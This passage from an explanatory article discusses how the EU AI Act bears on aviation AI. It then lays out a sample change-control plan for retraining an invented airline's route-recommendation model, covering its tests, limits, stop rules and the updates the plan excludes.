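Articles 15 and 43 do not bind aviation developers directly. The Act leaves civil aviation largely to aviation law, but Article 108 requires the EU to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it writes certain aviation rules on AI. EASA proposed NPA 2025-07 in response to that section. Article 15 is in Section 2, so its duty on feedback loops can reach aviation through those rules. Article 43 is in a different section, so aviation rules need not copy its exemption for planned changes. Copying it would have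 little effect anyway, because EASA would prevent continuous learning in safety-related systems.

As adopted in 2024, Article 108 covered rules on aircraft, air traffic management and drones, but not those on airline operations, which include dispatch. A European version of SMART would therefore have been closer to falling under the Act's requirements than a European version of Flyways. In 2025, the European Commission proposed amending both the Act and the EU's main aviation regulation, so a developer would have to check which rules Article 108 now covers. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

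The Act comes a little closer to covering road navigation directly. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic. An app that suggests routes to individual drivers probably isn't one, but software that a city used to control its traffic lights could be.

### A change plan for the invented airline

No aviation regulator has published an equivalent of the FDA's guidance, but an airline can still write its own plan. It could include the plan in the risk analysis of its safety management system and show it to the FAA inspectors who oversee the airline. The one-page plan below allows weekly retraining only for the modules that forecast delay and congestion, whose predictions the airline can check against what actually happens.

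| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Use | Recommending routes for the airline's current domestic network. A dispatcher decides on every route. |
| Weekly updates | The developer may retrain the delay and congestion forecasts on new records. Inputs, outputs and model design stay the same. |
| Quarterly updates | The developer may retrain the route ranking on flight outcomes and dispatchers' reasons. It may not add a new training signal. |
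| Data | Every record carries a model version. Unread suggestions count as missing. No desk supplies more than a quarter of the responses used for any route. |
| Tests for every update | The checker blocks all known illegal routes. Results on the hidden regression set are no worse than those of the frozen reference or the best version since. At most 1% of recommendations change in a replayed week, and dispatchers compare all of those. |
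| Total change | At most 10% of recommendations differ from the frozen reference, and routes pass no more than 5 miles closer to storms on average. |
| Release | Weekly updates spend one day in shadow mode. Quarterly updates go through two weeks of shadow mode, a canary release and a switchback test. |
| Stop | Retraining halts if a dispatcher accepts a dangerous route, the CUSUM total for safety rejections reaches 15, or dispatchers catch fewer than 80% of planted faults. The safety manager decides whether to roll back. |
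| Approval | The safety manager and a panel that includes working dispatchers approve the plan. It expires after a year. |

The limits on total change matter because the weekly limit is generous. If each update changed a random 1% of recommendations and none changed back, the eleventh update would take the total past 10%. Retraining would then stop, two weeks before the end of the quarter, and people would have to review how the model had changed.

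The weekly tests are weak evidence by themselves. A replayed week gives reviewers about 70 changed recommendations to compare. Even if they find no dangerous ones, the danger rate among changed recommendations could still be as high as about 4%, and the added risk as high as about 1 in 2,300. The plan therefore relies on the fixed limits from week to week and needs a larger review each quarter. If 10% of recommendations had changed by then, reviewers could compare a random 3,650 of the changed ones from a replayed year in about 183 hours. If they found no dangerous ones, the added risk would be below about 1 in 12,000. An airline that wanted stronger evidence would have to allow less change or pay for more reviewing.

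Many useful updates would fall outside the plan.

| Proposed change | Covered by the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the delay forecast on last week's arrivals | Yes, weekly | Same inputs, outputs and purpose |
| Enter a closed military area | Not needed | It is a data refresh, not a model update |
| Train the ranking on how quickly dispatchers accept routes | No | New training signal |
| Buy wind forecasts from another supplier | No | New inputs, even if the model stays the same |
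| Start flying to Florida | No | The old tests contain too few summer thunderstorms |
| Include time spent circling in the delay forecast | No | The output has a new meaning, and the fuel planner may count that time twice |
| Cut the fixed storm limit from 20 miles to 15 | No | Fixed limits need separate approval |
| Retrain after every response | No | Nobody could test each version |
| Send routes straight to pilots in flight | No | It removes the dispatcher, on whom the safety case depends |

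The airline could still make a change outside the plan, but it would have to assess the change separately, revise the safety case and usually amend the plan before the next update. The new Florida service is a good example, because on its first day the model would be the same but the situations it was used in would be different. If the plan listed only model updates, the airline could open the route without any review.

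The airline will also meet faults that can't wait for a separate assessment. Suppose dispatchers discover mid-quarter that the ranking underrates a kind of fast-moving storm. The plan doesn't allow anyone to retrain the ranking that week, but the duty manager can widen the storm limit from 20 miles to 30 the same afternoon, under the earlier rule that cautious changes can take effect before review. Routes will be longer than necessary while the developer retrains the ranking at the normal pace. The airline can restore the old limit once the new version has passed its tests.
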